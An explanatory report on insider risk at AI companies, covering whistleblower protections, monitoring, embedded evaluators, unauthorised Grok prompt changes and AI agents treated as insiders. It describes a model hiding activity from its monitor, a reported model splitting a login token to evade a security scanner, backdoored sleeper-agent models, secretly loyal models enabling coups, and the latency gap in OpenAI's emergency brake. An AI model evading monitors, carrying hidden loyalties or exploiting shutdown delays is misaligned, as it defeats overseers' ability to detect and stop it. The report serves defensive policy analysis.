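The EU's Whistleblower Directive is broader. It covers contractors and former staff as well as employees, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. Workers can report inside the company or go straight to an authority. They can also go public if they first reported to an authority and got no proper response, normally within three months. They can skip that step if they reasonably believe that the danger to the public is imminent, or that an authority would probably not help or could not prevent retaliation.

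Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors who report AI security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial danger to the public. Someone fired for making such a report could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and the employer could not force the case into private arbitration. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill, which will lapse when the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

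### One safety failure, four recipients

Suppose an unreleased model at a company in San Francisco hides its activity from the software that monitors it, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The model does this in ordinary use, not in a test designed to provoke it. SB 53 requires the company to report the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but the company does not. An engineer whose job is to assess these risks has a two-page summary of what happened.

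| Whom she tells | SB 53 | Trade-secret immunity | EU rules, if she worked in Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Protected | Not needed, since the secret stays inside | Protected |
| A regulator | Protected if she tells the Attorney General or a federal authority | Applies if she reports in confidence | Protected if she tells the right authority |
| A nonprofit evaluator | Not protected | Generally does not apply | Probably only under the conditions for going public |
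| A journalist | Not protected | Does not apply | Only under the conditions for going public |

Telling her manager is legally safe but may achieve little if the manager decided not to report the incident. She should still tell the manager, in writing, because she may later need to prove that the company knew of her concern. If she tells a friend on another team who has no power to investigate, SB 53 doesn't protect her.

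The regulator is her best choice outside the company. She can be wrong about the danger as long as her belief is reasonable. The Office of Emergency Services should have received the company's report, but it is not on SB 53's list of protected recipients. The older California law covers reports to any government agency, so it would probably protect her if she reported to the Office. A lawyer could check this first, and the federal immunity lets her show the lawyer the summary.

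A nonprofit evaluator may understand the failure better than any official, but the law treats it much like any other outsider. If the company has authorised an employee to share such material with the evaluator, she may not need whistleblower protection. If that authorisation is vague, she is in the position Korbak describes.

The journalist is the riskiest recipient for her, even though publicity may be what gets a response. The lawmakers who questioned OpenAI had learned of the ignored warnings only from a newspaper. California's shield law lets a journalist refuse to name her, but it does not stop her employer from searching its own logs.

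### How monitoring exposes a protected reporter

The engineer writes to the Attorney General from her work laptop and attaches the summary. Data-loss prevention software recognises the file and raises an alert about an unfamiliar destination. An analyst who knows nothing about the incident opens the alert, sees the engineer's name and the address, and asks her manager whether the transfer was approved. Everyone has done their job, but the manager now knows who reported the failure.

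Using a personal device may not be enough, because the access log shows who opened the incident file. If the Attorney General's questions include quotes from the file, the company can narrow its search to those people, as it can with the members of a compartment. Someone who opened the file twice that week will look more suspicious than the rest.

Monitoring can also give a company a pretext for dismissing a critic. If an employee breaks some minor data rule once a year on average, and the breaches occur at random, a search of three years of records has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − e^−3). The company would therefore rarely have to invent a violation. But an employee who has stolen something may also claim to be a whistleblower. Checking how the company treated others who broke the same rule helps to distinguish a pretext from a genuine case.

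Separation of duties can prevent much of the accidental exposure. Alerts about transfers to regulators, courts and lawyers could go to a small legal team that does not answer to the managers whom staff might report. That team would release a name only if it found signs of a crime. To deter thieves from abusing this arrangement, the company could limit each transfer to 50 megabytes. Moving a terabyte of model weights would then take 20,000 transfers, all to recipients such as the Attorney General.

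A hotline is not anonymous if staff can reach it only through a monitored laptop. An outside firm should run it, staff should be able to use it from their own phones, and investigators should be able to ask follow-up questions without learning who made the report. With narrow exceptions, EU law also forbids revealing the identity of whoever made a report to anyone but the staff authorised to handle it. The ban covers any detail from which someone could work out that identity, so in Paris the analyst's innocent question to the manager could cause a breach.

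Outside review matters most when a company wants to dismiss someone who has recently raised a concern. A retired judge, for example, could see the unredacted evidence and ask whether the company would have dismissed anybody else for the same conduct. During the review, the company could suspend the person's access on full pay, as in the fair investigation described earlier. Korbak and colleagues wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies only after losing their jobs. A review before the dismissals might have delayed OpenAI by a few weeks, and a finding in its favour would have been far more convincing than its own statement.

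### Evaluators with insider access

Employees would have less need to decide what to tell outsiders if outsiders could look for themselves. In September 2026 Altman promised to give independent evaluators continuing, employee-like access, and Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as a reason to abandon the promise. OpenAI has not done so, and in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

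Anthropic had gone first, reporting in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

OpenAI's assessors also publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. The terms seem to give METR more freedom at Anthropic, because OpenAI could describe almost anything inside the company as confidential. A delay also matters more when a dangerous model is about to go on sale than when the assessor is studying an old incident.

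METR has already tested the arrangement. In November 2026 it published an assessment of how fast Anthropic's AI research was speeding up, and separately concluded that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic let it publish those criticisms but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but the redactions don't seem narrow. Readers can see METR's conclusion but have to trust its judgement about the evidence that was removed.

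A regulator could receive the full version in confidence, which would let someone outside both organisations check whether the redactions were justified. Bank examiners have this advantage, since they work for the government and a bank cannot end their visits by declining to renew an agreement. But their reports are mostly secret, so METR can tell the public more than they can. Nolan (2026) argued in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. The new agreements weaken that control, but the companies still write the terms.

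Embedded evaluators could also give worried staff someone knowledgeable to talk to. For this to work, the company would have to promise in writing that employees may tell the evaluators anything within their scope without punishment, since SB 53 does not cover such conversations. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for much the same thing, a clear statement of how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

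Activity on the evaluators' own accounts is logged too. If managers can see which files METR opens and whose calendars it appears in, they can guess what it is investigating and who has been helping. The security team needs those records in case an evaluator's account is stolen, but the managers under review don't need them.

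## Who can change or stop a running model

An insider can also do serious harm without taking or revealing anything. Twice in the first half of 2025, xAI said that an employee had changed the instructions of its chatbot, Grok, without permission. Executives as well as engineers can alter a live model, and AI agents increasingly hold permissions like those of staff.

### The changes to Grok

Like most chatbots, Grok works from a system prompt, written instructions that the company places before every conversation. xAI let users see this prompt, and in February 2025 several X users noticed a new line telling Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed a former OpenAI employee who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", according to Nolan's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok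 blocks results* (2025). The employee had thought the change would help and hadn't asked anyone. xAI removed the line, and Babuschkin said that Musk, who runs the company, was not involved.

Babuschkin thought the episode showed that open prompts worked. They did expose the change, but only after it had reached the public.

At about 3.15 a.m. on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account that answers posts on X. Grok then began raising "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, including one about the television company HBO, Philstar (2025) reported. This time people noticed because the answers had so little to do with their questions. xAI said the change had broken its internal policies. The person responsible had bypassed the company's existing review process for prompts, according to Neowin. xAI did not name that person or say what happened to them.

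xAI made three promises, which The Decoder lists. It would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, tighten its reviews so that no employee could change a prompt alone, and set up a monitoring team that worked around the clock.

Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced this to a software update on the night of 7 July that restored old instructions. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", and another told it to match the tone of the post it was answering. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI took the bot offline, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

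The July update is weak evidence about whether xAI kept its promise to stop unauthorised changes, because xAI did not describe the update as unauthorised. It reflects worse on the other two promises. The programmer Simon Willison found that the line about political correctness was missing from xAI's published prompt history. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, he called xAI's manual publishing process "clearly not adequate" and suggested publishing each new prompt automatically. Sixteen hours is also a long time for a team that is supposed to be watching day and night. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), US lawmakers asked xAI that month which checks it had actually introduced after May.

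None of this required access to Grok's weights. The 76-character line added in February changed what Grok told everyone who asked about the subject. No file left the company, so egress limits and data-loss prevention software would have had nothing to block or detect. A company could fully secure its weights and still let one employee change what its model tells millions of people.

### One change, from draft to rollback

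Suppose a chatbot keeps sending people in distress to a helpline that has closed. In a well-run company, an engineer can propose a new instruction with the right number but cannot put it live herself.

Software first runs several thousand stored questions through the model, under the old instructions and then the new ones, and compares the answers. This test is needed because reviewers can miss a harmful instruction when they only read it. One of the July lines told Grok to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging, which most reviewers would probably have approved. xAI identified the harmful lines only by running experiments on the instructions. Using thousands of questions makes the test more likely to catch rare failures. If a change causes a terrible answer once in 1,000 conversations, 100 test answers have about a 10 per cent chance of including one (1 − 0.999^100), while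 5,000 have a more than 99 per cent chance.

A second person then approves the change, as with two-party authorisation for weights. The system should choose the approver, since an engineer who picks her own can pick a friend. The system then computes a short code from the approved text, and the machines that run the chatbot reject any instructions that don't match the code. This prevents the engineer from editing the text after approval. The machines should check all the standing instructions the model receives, because a check on the main prompt file alone could miss old instructions that arrive from another part of the software, as they did at xAI.

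The new instruction goes to 1 per cent of conversations for a day and then to all of them. A log records who wrote it, who approved it and when it went live. To make tampering detectable, the system adds a code to each entry, computed from that entry and the previous entry's code. If someone alters an old entry, the codes after it no longer match. An administrator could hide the change by recalculating the codes, so the company should regularly send the latest one to somebody outside the team, such as its auditor.

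Now suppose the engineer mistyped the number, and at 3 a.m., while the approver is asleep, the chatbot is sending people to a stranger's phone. Emergency access lets the engineer on duty act alone, but it should only let her restore an already approved version. If she could also write new instructions, anyone could avoid review by declaring an emergency. Her access expires after an hour, and the next morning a colleague reviews what she did.

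Rolling back to the old version takes minutes if the company has kept it ready, but the company cannot take back answers that people have already read. Rollback is much harder if the fault is in the weights, because the company has to find a copy made before the fault began and may not know when that was.

### When the insider runs the company

These controls depend on an approver who can refuse a change. In July 2025 Musk wrote, in a post reproduced by Maginative, that he had spent "several hours" trying to correct Grok through its system prompt. He may have followed the same review process as everyone else, but few engineers would reject wording that came from the head of the company.

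In *AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a few leaders of AI companies or governments could use AI to take control of a country. Anyone attempting a coup today needs soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom can refuse or warn others. If AI could do their jobs, the plotters would no longer need them. Davidson, who works at the Forethought Institute for AI Strategy, discusses the paper in Filan's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

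Exclusive access is one way this could happen. A company uses its AI to speed up its own research and pulls far ahead of its competitors. Its leaders keep the best model for themselves and set huge numbers of copies to work on hacking, weapons design and political strategy. Nobody outside the company has a comparable model, and few employees know what the copies are doing.

The leaders could also make models secretly loyal to them. Such a model would work normally for its customers, which might include an army, but would serve one person's interests when it mattered. A chief executive might need only a few trusted staff to train the loyalty in, or none if AI did the research. Models that help build their successors could pass the loyalty on. The paper points out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions because the rest of the army wanted to avoid bloodshed, so secretly loyal models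 in a small share of an army's systems might be enough for a coup.

No secretly loyal model of this kind is publicly known, but experiments make the idea more plausible. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Reacting to a date is far simpler than serving a person in situations nobody foresaw, so a real loyalty would be harder to build and might be exposed by accident.

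Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models to refuse to help anyone seize power, and to let outsiders check for hidden loyalties. Those checks need deep access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a concealed goal. Three teams found it, and the one that failed could not see the weights or the training data. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommend that companies tell outsiders how capable their models are and how the companies use their computing power, and that they share strong capabilities with several independent groups. They want governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier and to require that the AI obey the law.

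A company can follow RAND's advice that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights and still let more people use the model, inspect it and see what it is doing. Sharing capabilities does conflict with secrecy inside the company, which protects research from spies but also makes it easier for a leader to hide their actions.

Sceptics reasonably reply that competitors are often close behind, so a would-be dictator might face other companies' AI as well as human opponents. Automated research could widen a company's lead, but nobody knows by how much. And while people still operate most weapons, controlling software is different from controlling territory.

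Another objection is that a model trained to refuse its own developers would be harder to correct if its training went wrong. This is a reason to design the refusal narrowly. A model can decline to plan a coup and still let its developers retrain it or switch it off.

The danger from human plotters is connected to the danger of AI seizing power for itself, because plotters would have to give the AI enormous power and could not easily ask other people to check it. Plotters are therefore relevant even to people who worry more about AI seizing power and may see them as a distraction.

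The argument depends on AI far more capable than a chatbot with bad instructions, and no one knows how likely that is. Several of the safeguards are worth having anyway. Outside tests for hidden behaviour and logs of how a company uses its computers would also help against an engineer who tampers with training.

### Investigating a chief executive

An insider-risk team usually cannot investigate its own chief executive, who can dismiss the team's head, cut its budget or ask to see the investigation file. Babuschkin's assurance that Musk was not involved in the February change may well be true, but it came from a senior employee of Musk's company. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* noted in May that people had long questioned whether Musk or his lieutenants were interfering with Grok's answers. xAI could have settled the matter better by letting an outsider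 read the change log.

A board can partly protect the team. It can let the team's head report directly to a committee of independent directors, and bar the chief executive from dismissing that person without the committee's consent. It can also keep records of executives' access where no executive can delete them, and hire an outside law firm to run the investigation.

A board's legal power may have little effect in practice. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he was set to return. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of shareholder votes, so he could replace directors who tried to remove him.

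Someone outside the company would then have to act. The FBI can investigate a suspected crime, but it is unclear which law a chief executive would break just by training the company's own model to favour them. Lying about it to customers or investors would be easier to prosecute. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from a developer and get access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, without first proving a crime. Outside evaluators with access similar to that of staff may notice a problem sooner than any official, but the company decides whether to renew their agreements.

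All of them would probably need a tip from an employee. If AI takes over most of the research, fewer people will be able to give one.

### AI agents as insiders

AI agents at these companies now read code, run experiments and change files, often with the permissions of the employee who started them. In October 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that companies should treat AI models as they treat powerful insiders. He wrote that any capable actor with access to important systems, malicious or not, can make a mistake or fall under someone else's control.

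His main rule is that the controls on a model must sit outside it, where the model cannot change them. He also wants tamper-proof records of every meaningful action, audits that don't rely on the model under audit, quick disclosure of failures and an "emergency brake" that lets an authorised person stop a model in the middle of a task. According to *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026), he added in a talk in Sydney that each agent should have its own identity and permissions. Microsoft sells software for managing identities and permissions, so it would profit if companies took this advice. The advice is still sound, because if an agent uses an employee's account, the log cannot show which of them deleted a file.

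Rules that check one action at a time may not be enough. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to use a login token (a code that works like a password), but a security scanner blocked it. The model split the token into two disguised pieces, rejoined them when it needed the token, and told its user that it was avoiding the scanner. OpenAI paused the model and built a monitor that reads the whole session and can stop it.

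OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes an emergency brake for its research systems. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of models in training, and when they detect something serious, they send the job's identification number to a central system. The next time that job requests output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and blocks the request. The shutdown can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores earlier permissions, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). OpenAI wants to make the shutdown immediate. If the central system breaks down or someone tampers with it, every job that depends on it stops.

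In 35 seconds, an agent running at 100 tokens a second could write 3,500 tokens, enough for a small program. Blocking the agent's output also does not stop a program it has already started on another machine.

Deciding whether to stop a model can take much longer than stopping it. Under a rule OpenAI announced in August, staff had 30 minutes to show that an alert was false before the company halted the process, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power the work required.

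The power to stop a running model creates its own insider risk, because an angry employee could use it to halt the company's research. A sensible rule would let one person stop a model but require two to restart it, since a wrongful restart could let a dangerous model continue, which is worse than the delay from a wrongful stop.

The controls on staff carry over to agents unevenly.

| Control on staff | How well it works on AI agents |
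|---|---|
| Individual accounts and logs | Well, if agents don't borrow their users' accounts |
| Least privilege | Well; access can end with each task |
| Suspension | Well, and with no lost pay, but the company has to stop every copy |
| Behaviour analytics | Partly; agents have no normal working day, but monitors can read their written reasoning |
| A second person's approval | Poorly if the second "person" is a copy of the same model |
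| Background checks | Not at all; testing before use is the nearest substitute |
| Fingerprint doors | Not at all; agents work over the network |
| Fear of dismissal or prison | Nobody should rely on it |

Approval is the easiest of these to get wrong. If each reviewer misses one dangerous change in ten, two reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated would both miss only one in 100, but two copies of the same model may miss the same one in ten. Nadella therefore says no model should verify its own work. Using a different company's model would help, though models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. Nadella also warns that using one model to monitor another can leave a company with "nested black boxes".

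Companies can repeat a test on an agent in a way they can't with an engineer, who would remember the first one. OpenAI put its model back into situations where it had misbehaved, this time with the new monitor running, and found that the monitor caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the actions it missed to be minor.

A dishonest employee can also misuse an agent. If the agent can open files that its user can't, the user only has to ask for a summary. An agent should therefore have no more access than the person it is working for. OpenAI's monitor for long sessions pauses the agent and asks the user whether to continue. This works when the agent has misunderstood an honest user, but a user who told it to copy the weights will press continue. When a pause involves weights or security controls, someone else should decide whether the agent continues.
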